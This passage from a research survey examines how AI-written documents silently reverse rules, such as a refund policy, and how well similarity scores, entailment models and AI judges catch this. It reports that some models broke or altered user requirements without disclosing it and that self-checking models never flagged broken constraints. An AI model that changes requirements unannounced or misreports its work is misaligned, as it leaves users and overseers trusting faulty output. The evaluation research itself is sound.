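Such a warning could miss rule reversals because a model can become more certain after it loses the rule. In the invented refund example, the three continuations have an entropy of 1.20 when the rule is in the prompt, and store credit has a 9% chance. If a summary has dropped the rule, store credit has an 84% chance, but the entropy is only 0.76. The model is more certain without the rule because common practice strongly favors one answer. Software that checked only uncertain passages would therefore be less likely to check the script once the rule was missing.

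The averages also don't show how often entropy is as high in correct passages, such as the start of a new scene, where many continuations are reasonable, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the warning would produce. Both models are small by current standards, and this evidence is too limited to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model "does not err unknowingly".

### Requirements carried from one output to the next

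A manager who asks an AI for a policy, then an FAQ, then a script needs all three to follow the same refund rule. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this as one of 23 aspects of how AI agents behave. They had 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each do 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times. Another model played the user, answering questions and asking for up to two revisions.

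An AI judge read each session and decided what had happened to the user's requirements, corrections and any content that was meant to stay the same. Apart from "not applicable", it had four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| All preserved | Every later output keeps all the requirements that apply |
| Recovered after reminder | The model drops a requirement, restores it when the user points this out, and keeps it from then on |
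| Inconsistently preserved | Some outputs apply a requirement and others omit or change it |
| Never applied | The model knows a requirement but never applies it |

The judge chose "inconsistently preserved" in 27.4% of the cases where the question applied, averaged over 14 of the models. This is a high rate for sessions with at most two revisions, and it comes from much newer models than those in DELEGATE-52 or ConStory-Bench. But the average weights all 14 models equally, and several are small, so the strongest models could have much lower rates.

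The figure also leaves out sessions labeled "never applied", in which a requirement did not appear in any output. For Gemma 4 12B, this label made up at least 10.3% of all judgments, because the least common of the four labels, "recovered after reminder", made up 10.3%. A measure of how often requirements fail should include both "never applied" and "inconsistently preserved".

The 27.4% figure includes more than rule reversals. The label covers omissions as well as changes, so a session whose second output never mentions store credit would count the same as one whose second output offers it. The requirements also include matters of taste and format, and the later outputs are mostly revisions or additions to one answer rather than separate documents for different readers.

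The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83.5% of labels across all 23 aspects. Song and colleagues measured this agreement on only 17 sessions and don't give a separate figure for requirements. All three annotators chose the same label in only 47% of cases.

The researchers also asked 14 of the models to describe their own typical behaviour using the same labels, except "not applicable". The models chose "inconsistently preserved" in 67.9% of their answers, far more often than the judge chose it for their work. In DRIFTBENCH, by contrast, models that checked their own proposals never flagged a broken constraint. A model may describe itself as losing requirements and still mark a faulty text as correct, so its self-description doesn't help find the error.

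AgentHabit also covers requests whose requirements can't all be met, such as refunding only to the original card within five days when that card has expired. On average, the models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative in 42.8% of such cases. GPT and Claude models generally did this, apart from some smaller versions. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. A phone script written that way could offer store credit with no note to the manager that the refund rule couldn't be met.

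## Tests of similarity and entailment scores

If a model breaks the refund rule without telling the manager, software might still find the offending line by comparing the script with the rule. A similarity score is the way to do this that takes the least compute. But a sentence that reverses the rule usually keeps more of its wording than a faithful restatement does, so a score based on wording rates the reversal as the closer match.

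The instruction "Withhold the study drug" and its reversal, "Administer the study drug", contain five distinct words between them and share three, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.60. "Do not give the trial medicine" is a faithful paraphrase of the instruction, but the two contain nine distinct words and share only "the", so their index is 1/9, or 0.11. Any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the reversal.

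The problem gets worse as sentences get longer. If a sentence has n distinct words and an edit swaps one of them for a new word, the index is

$$J = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The full instruction in Frias's test set is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". It has 11 distinct words, so changing "withhold" to "administer" gives an index of 0.83. In an instruction with 40 distinct words, the same change would give 0.95, although the reversal matters just as much.

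Embeddings are supposed to capture that "drug" and "medicine" are similar in meaning, but they can fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a near-copy that adds the words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, but embeddings also gave high scores to damaged documents in DELEGATE-52, and researchers have measured the problem with negation for years.

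### Earlier work on embeddings and negation

Blagec, Xu and colleagues trained embedding models on 1.7 million biomedical articles and compared the models' scores with expert ratings of 100 sentence pairs (*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, 2021, first published in 2019). The best single model reached a correlation of 0.819 with the experts, but the Jaccard index, which only counts words, reached 0.751. Shared wording is a good guide to shared meaning in ordinary pairs, so a model that relies on it can do well on a benchmark of such pairs.

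The researchers also made a few pairs in which one sentence negated the other or replaced a word with its opposite. All six models they tested gave these contradictory pairs higher average scores than pairs the experts had rated as highly similar. With sent2vec, for instance, negated pairs averaged 0.97 and highly similar pairs 0.71. The gap was below 0.01 for two of the other models, and the three groups contained only 13, 7 and 11 pairs, so the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. They attributed the antonym scores to the way these models learn what a word means from the words around it, since opposites such as "withhold" and "administer" tend to appear in the same surroundings.

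Newer embedding models do better. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight general-purpose models by giving them a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated copy. On average, the models scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negated copy in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In one failure, bge-large scored "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" at 0.89 against "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as nearly equivalent, and at 0.94 against its own negation. On a harder test that combined negations with antonyms and offered three choices, the models averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing.

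Cao then tried giving more weight to the numbers in each embedding that respond most to negation. Weights learned from 200 examples from the harder test raised the average from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about two points, so an adjustment for one kind of reversal may help little with another.

Retraining the models has a different drawback. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) contrasts ordinary search, where any text on the right topic is useful, with matching that should succeed only if two texts make the same claim. It reports that training models to notice small changes in meaning makes their search ability generalise less well. A shop that searches its documents with an embedding model may therefore need a different one to check its rules.

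### An audit that holds wording constant

In most of these comparisons, the contradictory pairs shared nearly all their words and the paraphrases didn't. The scores could therefore mean either that embeddings miss the change in meaning or that differences in wording drown it out. Frias designed his audit, published in August 2026, to separate the two. He started from 20 original texts and gave each one four variants. For the study-drug instruction, they might look like this (all but "Administer the study drug" are invented):

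| | Most words kept | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Withhold the trial drug. | Do not give participants their medicine. |
| **Opposite decision** | Administer the study drug. | Give participants their medicine as usual. |

That produced 80 pairs for two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are distinct and the other about whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias matched the word overlap before he ran any embedding model, so he couldn't choose pairs to suit the result.

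He reports most results as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. An AUROC of 1 means every faithful pair scores higher than every reversal, 0.5 is what random scoring would give, and 0 means every reversal scores higher than every faithful pair.

He tested seven embedding models in nine configurations. When he compared reversals worded much like the original with restatements worded differently, as people naturally write them, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and never above 0.04. When he held word overlap constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. At a matched overlap of about 0.72, the two strongest models, bge and mxbai, reached between 0.79 and 0.90. Some embeddings can therefore distinguish reversals from restatements, but the usual comparison hides this.

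This ability is hard to use in practice, because a deployed check applies one cut-off to texts with every degree of overlap. The best cut-offs for close and distant pairs typically differed by 0.26 on the cosine scale. Frias also tried five cut-offs from software or vendors' advice. He measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of reversals rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.525, and no combination of model, task and cut-off exceeded 0.7.

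### A guard that flagged nothing

Frias also audited a production system's "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it flagged none of them.

The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832, well above the guard's cut-off. Other models might never score a pair below that cut-off either. In Cao's measurements, E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as dissimilar. A stricter cut-off wouldn't have worked, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the range for the others. Even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test answers, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58.

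The guard's score did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", with an AUROC of 0 on the first test set and 0.125 on the second. For changed quantities and units, the AUROC was 0.16 and 0.067. Negation, which people usually blame, was close to chance at 0.433 and 0.442. A shop using this guard would probably miss both "agents should confirm the order number" and a return window cut from 30 days to 14.

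Similar checks in other software have the same weakness. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a filter that removes redundant documents. On Frias's test pairs, it discarded the document that disagreed with the original 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model. If a shop's FAQ contradicted its policy in nearly the same words, such a filter could delete one of them as a duplicate and hide the conflict. Frias read the test suites for four such components and found no test that included two texts with similar wording but opposite decisions.

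*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a business system that reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. Its developers tested 200 questions, of which 146 should not have matched a stored one, including 30 that reversed the original with a negation. All 146 passed the similarity step, and only later checks rejected them. The similarity step also rejected 7 of the 54 genuine matches because their scores fell below its cut-off. The developers chose questions that embeddings tend to confuse, so ordinary use would produce fewer false matches.

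### Repairs that didn't carry over

Frias tested two repairs to the drift guard on its test sets and recorded his predictions beforehand. In the first, he replaced the guard's embedding model with mxbai, one of the two strongest in his audit. It scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, both slightly worse than chance. The second repair combined the cosine with the Jaccard index to account for shared wording. He expected it to pass, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second.

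A separate session, with no access to the earlier texts or the code, wrote the second set. Its faithful rewrites varied much more in wording, with Jaccard indexes from 0.06 to 0.79, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the author, so the correction no longer fitted. Someone who tested the correction only on the first set would have thought it worked.

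He also had an earlier result for an entailment model. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

The audit is small, and one person designed it. One model generated the test texts, which are short instructions about software and clinical trials, and one annotator supplied the labels. Each cell of the design has only ten pairs, so most of the results for individual models could be due to chance, and the ranking of the embedding models is uncertain. The result for the drift guard is firmer because the scores were far from its cut-off, but it describes only one deployed system.

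### Reversing the law in French

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, September 2026) is a larger test, with 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. One edit replaces "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), and others remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or swap the insurer and the insured. The main edits change polarity, obligation, parties, quantity, scope or time order. These are all the forms of reversal in the refund example except the invented exception. On average, an edited sentence has a Jaccard index of 0.93 with its original.

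Baral measures how far each score falls when the law changes, relative to how far it could fall. If s is the original sentence, s′ the edited one, u an unrelated sentence from the same statutes, and m the score for a pair, then

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 1 means that the score treats the reversed sentence like an unrelated one, and a margin of 0 means that it doesn't react to the edit at all. These are some of the results, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

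| Score | Identical pair | Reversed pair | Unrelated pair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| AI judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Jaccard index | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, an embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

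BERTScore compares two texts by matching the embeddings of their individual tokens. The seven embedding and BERTScore measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, all smaller than the margin for a plain count of shared words.

Those seven measures always scored the identical pair above the reversed one, so a cut-off of 0.999 might catch most of the edits. That would be enough for a shop that only copies its rules word for word. But a phone script has to rephrase the rules, and such a strict cut-off would reject nearly every rephrased rule.

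### Entailment in both directions

The entailment model did best when Baral used it to estimate both whether the edited sentence follows from the original and whether the original follows from the edited sentence, then kept the lower score. Either direction alone gave a much smaller margin, 0.424 for the first and 0.473 for the second.

An entailment test run in only one direction can miss a weakened obligation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the step from obligation to permission as a valid inference. A classifier that follows this logic will label "agents may confirm the order number" as entailed by "agents must confirm the order number". Only the reverse test will reveal the change, since a permission doesn't imply a duty. Models don't always apply this logic, however. Given a statement that someone must look after their health, GPT-4o did not infer that the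 person "can choose to" do so, because it interpreted that phrase as meaning that the act was optional.

Two-way entailment suits a clause-by-clause rewrite, where the new version should contain everything in the old one, but it suits a document set less well. An FAQ might correctly state that "refunds go to the original card" and leave out store credit. The refund rule entails that sentence, but the sentence doesn't entail the whole rule, so a two-way check would flag a harmless omission. The FAQ would instead need a check for contradictions, which LEXFLIP doesn't measure.

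### An AI judge's partial credit

Baral also asked the model deepseek-chat to rate out of ten how closely each pair matched in legal meaning, deducting a point for each error. It gave identical sentences 10 and unrelated ones 1.06. Sentences whose legal effect had been reversed averaged 6.69, a score that a reader could easily take as a sign of a mostly accurate rewrite.

The scoring instructions seem to explain much of this leniency. Under them, one wrong word counts as one error, even if it reverses an otherwise correct clause. When Baral compared prompts, the margin was 0.421 with the detailed instructions and 0.687 with a bare request that omitted the list of error types. The second margin is about as good as that of two-way entailment. The judge also penalized lost obligations more than new ones, giving 4.72 when a duty became a permission and 8.02 when a permission became a duty.

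### Agreement with human ratings

A shop that chooses checking software by how well its scores agree with people's ratings may pick the wrong measure. Baral also used FRJUDGE, a set of 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4-turbo had simplified and five law students had rated for legal meaning. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses had a correlation of 0.641 with the average rating, higher than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment measure. Two-way entailment had a correlation of 0.395. Yet in LEXFLIP, the difference in length was the measure least sensitive to a reversal.

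The most common error in those simplified clauses was omission, which usually shortens a clause, so length predicted the ratings without indicating whether the law had changed. The students also disagreed widely, with ratings averaging 7.61 out of ten from three of them and 4.34 from the other two. A measure that detects the most common error can agree well with ratings like these even if it misses a rarer and more serious one.

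### Why entailment does well in one test and badly in the other

The entailment model in LEXFLIP reacted strongly to reversals, but the one in Frias's audit did no better than chance on the second test set. The tests differ in several ways:

| | Second test set in the audit | LEXFLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Text | English instructions for software and clinical trials | Quebec statutes in French |
| Sample | 30 changed instructions and 10 faithful rewrites | 373 edited sentences |
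| Entailment model | Not named | mDeBERTa-XNLI, run in both directions |
| Comparison | Changed instructions with faithful rewrites | Edited sentences with identical and unrelated ones |
| Result | AUROC of 0.533 | Margin of 0.670 |

Of these differences, the comparison probably matters most. LEXFLIP contains no faithful paraphrases, so a model could do well on it by giving a low score to any change in wording. Suppose mDeBERTa-XNLI gave faithful paraphrases the same average score as reversed sentences, 0.265. Its margin would still be 0.67, because the formula doesn't include paraphrases. But if the scores for the two groups had the same distribution, the AUROC would be 0.5. So both published results could be correct even for the same model.

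There is some evidence that entailment models mark down faithful text. In LEXFLIP, mDeBERTa-XNLI gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment score of only 0.78. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) measured how rewriting summaries without changing their meaning affected their scores. Two entailment-based measures fell moderately for some kinds of rewrite, and another consistency measure, AlignScore, fell sharply on legal text. Those tests compared summaries with long documents, so they show that such false alarms occur but not how often they would with single rules.

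The form of the edits may also have helped in LEXFLIP. Entailment models learn from many examples with negations, antonyms and changed quantifiers, and Baral acknowledges that the edits resemble this training data. Frias's changes included deleted constraints, which a one-way check can miss because the shortened instruction still follows from the full one. If he tested only whether the original entailed the rewrite, his model would tend to pass both these deletions and weakened obligations. Language is a less likely cause, since most entailment training data is in English and the better result came from French.

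The audit's result is also imprecise. Its 30 changed instructions and 10 faithful rewrites make 300 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.533 is equivalent to ranking 160 of them correctly. Moving one faithful rewrite from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, or from worse than guessing to moderately useful. The 0.831 on the first set is based on only five faithful rewrites.

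LEXFLIP is therefore good evidence that two-way entailment scores respond to small reversals that barely change embeddings. The audit tested something more useful, whether entailment can tell a reversal from a faithful rewrite, but its sample was too small to give an answer. Baral recommends adding paraphrases to the next version of LEXFLIP, which would test this directly.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

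Both tests used reversals written for the purpose. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test that also includes some natural contradictions. Annotators compared each sentence of an answer with each sentence of its source documents and marked support or contradiction. This yielded only 94 natural contradictions, so the team wrote more than 3,000 others. Some were explicit, using a negation, an antonym or a changed fact, and others required the reader to draw an inference.

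An off-the-shelf entailment model, DeBERTa-v3, found 70% of the contradictions in the test portion, but only 52% of the pairs it flagged were contradictions. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures on a scale from 0 to 100, was 67 for explicit contradictions and 53 for implicit ones. The edits in LEXFLIP are explicit contradictions.

The natural contradictions were much harder to detect. Chu and colleagues trained a model on their own data to classify one pair of sentences at a time. Its F1 score for contradictions was 70 across the whole test, but it found just 1 of the 24 natural ones. Another version, with the same underlying model and training data, processed the whole answer and all its sources together and found 18. Half of the 24 could be understood only in the context of other sentences, which partly explains the difference, but the first model also missed 11 of the other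 12. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that results on planted reversals can greatly overstate how well a check will detect contradictions that models write unprompted.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) used an entailment model to look for privacy policies that make a promise in one place and describe a conflicting practice in another. The model flagged 704 pairs of statements in policies from 123 companies. A panel of three AI judges reviewed the 263 pairs that were also similar enough in wording and confirmed 25, or 9.5%. Nobody has compared the panel's verdicts with those of human experts, so the true share could be higher or lower. The search also covered practices that undermine a promise without strictly contradicting it.

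One would still expect a low share of correct flags when contradictions are rare. Suppose a document set has 200 sentences about refunds, one of which reverses the rule, and the check catches that sentence but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 11 flags, only one of them right. These figures are invented, but they show how a check whose flags are right about half the time on a test full of contradictions can have about nine in ten flags wrong on real documents.

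Entailment models also make mistakes that matter particularly for rules. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that one model gave a high entailment score to the meaningless fragment "Bar is at" because its words matched the source. The model also sometimes seemed to confuse having an obligation with carrying it out, such as having homework with doing it. Brackin cites an entailment model trained on general text that was only 66% accurate on a statute-law task, whereas such models exceed 90% on general benchmarks.

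Filtering by similarity can also remove real contradictions before the entailment model runs. To reduce noise, Brackin initially dropped pairs whose embeddings were not similar enough. In a later run without that cut-off, and with different judges, the panel confirmed the less similar pairs at roughly the same rate as the others. Including them raised the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction from 13.0% to 20.3%. Another filter discarded pairs in which the practice looked like a standard exception, such as sharing data with consent. The judges happened to have reviewed 30 of those pairs from an earlier run and confirmed eight, nearly three times the usual rate.

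Both filters could remove the store-credit line from a check on the refund script, because the line is written as an exception and its Jaccard index with the rule is only 0.26. A similarity score can therefore fail by letting a minimal edit pass because its wording is so close to the rule, or by excluding an invented exception from the comparison because its wording isn't close enough.

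## Tests of language models as checkers

An AI judge that reads the whole refund script doesn't need a similarity filter to choose which lines to compare with the rule. The question in its prompt partly determines whether it finds the store-credit line.

### Ways to set up a judge

The simplest approach is to give the model the script and all the rules and ask for one score. If one line in a hundred offers store credit, a score of 9 out of 10 may describe the script fairly, but it doesn't help the manager. Even very short texts can get partial credit, as the reversed sentences in LEXFLIP did.

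With a narrower prompt, the judge checks whether the script obeys one rule. It still has to search the whole script, and it can easily miss a violation if every other line obeys the rule. Software can also split the script into passages so that the judge checks whether each one is compatible with the rule. That leaves almost nothing to search, but the judge no longer sees the surrounding lines, so it might wrongly flag "the agent can offer store credit" when it appears in a list of common mistakes.

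Many benchmarks instead ask a judge to choose the better of two texts. One of them wins even if both offer store credit.

| Setup | What the judge returns | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole text | A number | A reversed line in an otherwise good script |
| One question per rule | Yes or no for each rule | A line that breaks a rule the script obeys elsewhere |
| The rule and one passage | Compatible or not | A conflict that depends on other lines |
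| Two whole texts | The better text | A reversal that both texts contain |

### One requirement at a time

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 questions. Each question contains an instruction, an answer that a model really wrote, and one requirement from the instruction. The judge decides whether the answer meets that requirement. Scores are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

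GPT-4o scored 84% on the 2,034 easier questions but 56% on the 1,452 harder ones. On the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%.

These figures don't show how often a judge errs on ordinary text, because the benchmark contains only disputed cases. Four models first checked each answer against its full list of requirements, and the researchers discarded every requirement on which the four agreed. The models then judged the remaining requirements one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer and the question went into the easier set. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their arguments, and the question went into the harder set only if these two agreed. So o3 helped write the answer key for the set on which it came first. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of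 160 answers in the key, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the key.

Discarding the cases where all four models gave the same verdict also removed any violation that all four missed, since each would have marked the answer as acceptable. A fluent invented exception could easily be such a violation.

Pan and colleagues also varied the prompt on a sample of the questions:

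| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements together, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| All requirements together, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One requirement, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One requirement, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Asking GPT-4.1 about each requirement separately raised its score by about 12 points, and asking for written reasons raised it by about 7. The gain from separate questions is probably smaller in ordinary use. Every requirement in the benchmark had caused disagreement when models checked a full list, so the benchmark favours cases that full lists handle badly. The answer key for the easier questions also came from verdicts on one requirement at a time, which may favour separate questions. But separate questions also helped on the harder set, where the key came from the review by o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

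Judges' scores were also closer together when the questions were narrower. Three judges scored the same set of answers by Qwen2.5-7B. When they were given full lists and wrote no reasons, GPT-5.1 scored the answers at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. When they answered separate questions and wrote reasons, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

The four judges in a breakdown by type had no special trouble with prohibitions. All of them scored slightly above their own averages on "content exclusion", the category that seems closest to "store credit is never offered". However, checking that a text leaves out a topic is easier than checking what it says about one. The refund script has to mention store credit, and the judge has to work out whether it offers any.

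### Judges that answer yes too often

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges give correct and consistent verdicts. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. The small model Qwen3-4B answered the instructions, and human annotators labelled each constraint as met, partly met or unmet. Each judge then labelled all the constraints for an answer in a single reply.

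Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the seven models, labelling 85.8% of constraints correctly. But the annotators had labelled 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%, higher than both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that chose its judge by overall accuracy could end up with one that rarely finds a violation.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages a separate F1 score for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The always-yes program would score 0.31. Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.64, so the judges find some violations, but far from reliably. Only 98 constraints were unmet or partly met, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

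The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which most judges labelled as met more often than as partly met. The refund script could also look partly compliant, because it obeys the rule on every line but one. But the rule contains the word "never", so that one line is enough to violate it. DRIFTBENCH's judge was also lenient, and accepted constraints that human raters marked as violated.

To measure stability, the researchers ran each judge five times on the same material, with random variation in its output. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave inconsistent labels for 6.6% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning for 14.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B for 35.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable, at 2.9%, but not especially accurate. A judge that gives the same label all five times may still be wrong, since the always-yes program would also be perfectly stable.

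Harmless changes to the prompt, such as listing the constraints in a different order, altered between 3% and 11% of labels. For several commercial judges, labels for constraints on faithfulness to supplied material were among the least stable, and checking a script against a rule is a similar task. The prompt changes corrected wrong labels about as often as they introduced errors.

In a more recent test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol whether each of 2,294 answers broke any of its explicit instructions. The model made the opposite error more often, wrongly flagging 28% of the answers that followed their instructions and missing 14% of those that didn't. It caught 98% of answers with three or more broken constraints but only 76% of those with one, which are more like a script with a single reversed line. The prompt asked for a verdict without an explanation, so asking for written reasons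 might improve these results, as it did in RubricEval.

The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of all its verdicts and to 69% of its wrong ones. A manager who reviewed only the verdicts with less than 90% confidence would miss most of the wrong ones.

### Choosing between two texts

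A judge can also prefer a polished text to one that follows the rules. LLMBar, a benchmark Zeng and colleagues released in 2023, pairs an answer that follows an instruction with one that subtly departs from it. Lee and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that style can lead judges to choose the less compliant answer. A sentence that quietly reverses a rule reads well by definition, and the expired-card line also makes the script seem more helpful.

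*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 newer judges a harder version of this task. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations based on machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. In each pair, the assistant makes a single planted mistake in one conversation and handles a similar situation correctly in the other.

Two of the seven types of mistake are close to a rule reversal. In "self-contradiction", a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim. For example, a shop might first say "refunds go only to the original card" and later say "refunds normally go to the original card". In "instruction forgetting", a later answer violates a directive the user gave early on but still sounds plausible. Tang and colleagues required every type of mistake to be hard to spot on the surface, and the flawed turn to match the others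 in tone and length.

A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and also identifies the flawed turn and the type of mistake. The researchers put judges and pairs on one rating scale, where

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-J)/400}}$$

J is the judge's rating and D is the pair's difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762. For a pair with a difficulty of 1,500, the formula gives Gemini a 93% chance of a fully correct answer and gpt-oss-20b a 1% chance. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that costs less than a tenth as much as Gemini, has a 75% chance.

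The best judges can therefore often find a subtle flaw and explain it. But the ratings combine all seven types of mistake, so they don't give a detection rate for contradictions alone. Judges are also told that one conversation is worse and given a sound one for comparison, while a manager with one script has neither advantage. When the judges scored conversations from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, their ranking changed noticeably (the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.81).

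GPT-5.5 came second in the ranking, but it had written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges barely changed rank. Planting the flaws therefore inflates a model's rank as a judge. These flaws were deliberate, so the result doesn't show that a model is good at catching its own accidental mistakes.

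Better prompts helped less here than in RubricEval. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts for Opus 4.7 that added things such as decision rules, step-by-step reasoning and hints about the categories. None made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. This may be because all four prompts kept the same broad task, while the RubricEval prompts made each task smaller.

RankJudge also drops pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, then drops the hardest 5% of the rest, where a human audit found the labels least reliable. That makes sense for ranking judges, but like RubricEval's selection, it leaves out flaws that every judge misses.

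### Contradictions between documents

The refund script and the policy may conflict on a point that they word differently, so a judge has to find the two passages before it can compare them. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, tested this with pairs of design documents from a banking system. They planted two mismatches in the second document of each pair and asked three GPT models to check the pair for consistency.

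GPT-4o found 96% of the mismatches in documents of up to 500 Japanese characters and 89% in those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters, but only 47% at 5,000 to 6,000 and 33% at 6,000 to 7,000. In the company's trials in the car industry, nearly 70% of design documents were longer than 5,000 characters.

Part of that drop came from the setup. The models first had to convert spreadsheet tables into a more readable format, and they sometimes lost data from long documents. But they also failed to flag mismatches even when no data was lost. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer documents. Most of the planted errors were also simpler than a reversal. For example, a process was called "execute" in one document and "execution" in the other. Even so, anyone using a model as a checker should test it on full-length documents, because tests on short samples could miss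 this kind of failure.

The contracts and policies in LegalWiz are more like the shop's document set. Mantravadi and colleagues generated 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company. To create a contradiction between two documents, they took a statement from the first and wrote its opposite into the second. They left the original statement out of the second document, so a judge that received only that document would have nothing to compare the opposite statement with.

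In their prompt, they asked for direct, confident contradictions and ruled out hedging words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes". That excludes contradictions that weaken a duty to "may", and probably most that invent an exception. A judge could therefore do well on these documents and still miss the store-credit line.

Their detection system can also stop a conflict from reaching the judge. An entailment model examines each pair of sentences first, and GPT-4o receives a pair only if that model labels it a contradiction or has a confidence of 0.7 or less. GPT-4o may therefore never check a duty that has been weakened to a permission, because an entailment model can confidently accept that change. For the pairs that GPT-4o does check, the system combines both verdicts:

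$$s = \frac{p_E\,\ell_E + p_J\,\ell_J}{p_E + p_J}$$

Each ℓ is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, and each p is the confidence of the entailment model (E) or the judge (J). The system reports a contradiction if s is above 0.5. When the two disagree, the system therefore uses the more confident one's answer, which is risky if judges are often confident when they are wrong.

Finding a contradiction in a document seems to be harder than judging whether two given statements conflict. People who read whole LegalWiz documents missed more than half of the contradictions, but annotators who labelled pairs of statements from different documents agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, and the system had already selected likely pairs. Still, a judge that quotes two conflicting sentences could save a reader most of the search.

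Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol on 891 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, about half with a planted contradiction. It missed 31% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. It detected 90% of contradictions involving negation or numbers and 71% of those involving other facts. It found 93% of contradictions created by inserting a sentence, but only 53% of those created by replacing an existing one.

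A contradiction that replaces a sentence may be harder to find because it can remove the clearest statement of the original claim. If the store-credit line replaced the script's only statement of the refund rule, the judge would need to see the rule itself, or at least the policy, to catch the contradiction.

### How many flags are real

As with entailment models, most of a judge's flags can be wrong when reversals are rare. The chance that a flag is right depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f, and the share π of sentences that really reverse a rule:

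$$P(\text{reversal} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

As an example with invented rates, suppose a document set has 1,000 sentences, two of which reverse the refund rule. The judge catches 80% of reversals and wrongly flags 3% of the other sentences. On average, it flags 1.6 reversals and about 30 harmless sentences, so only about 5% of its roughly 32 flags are right.

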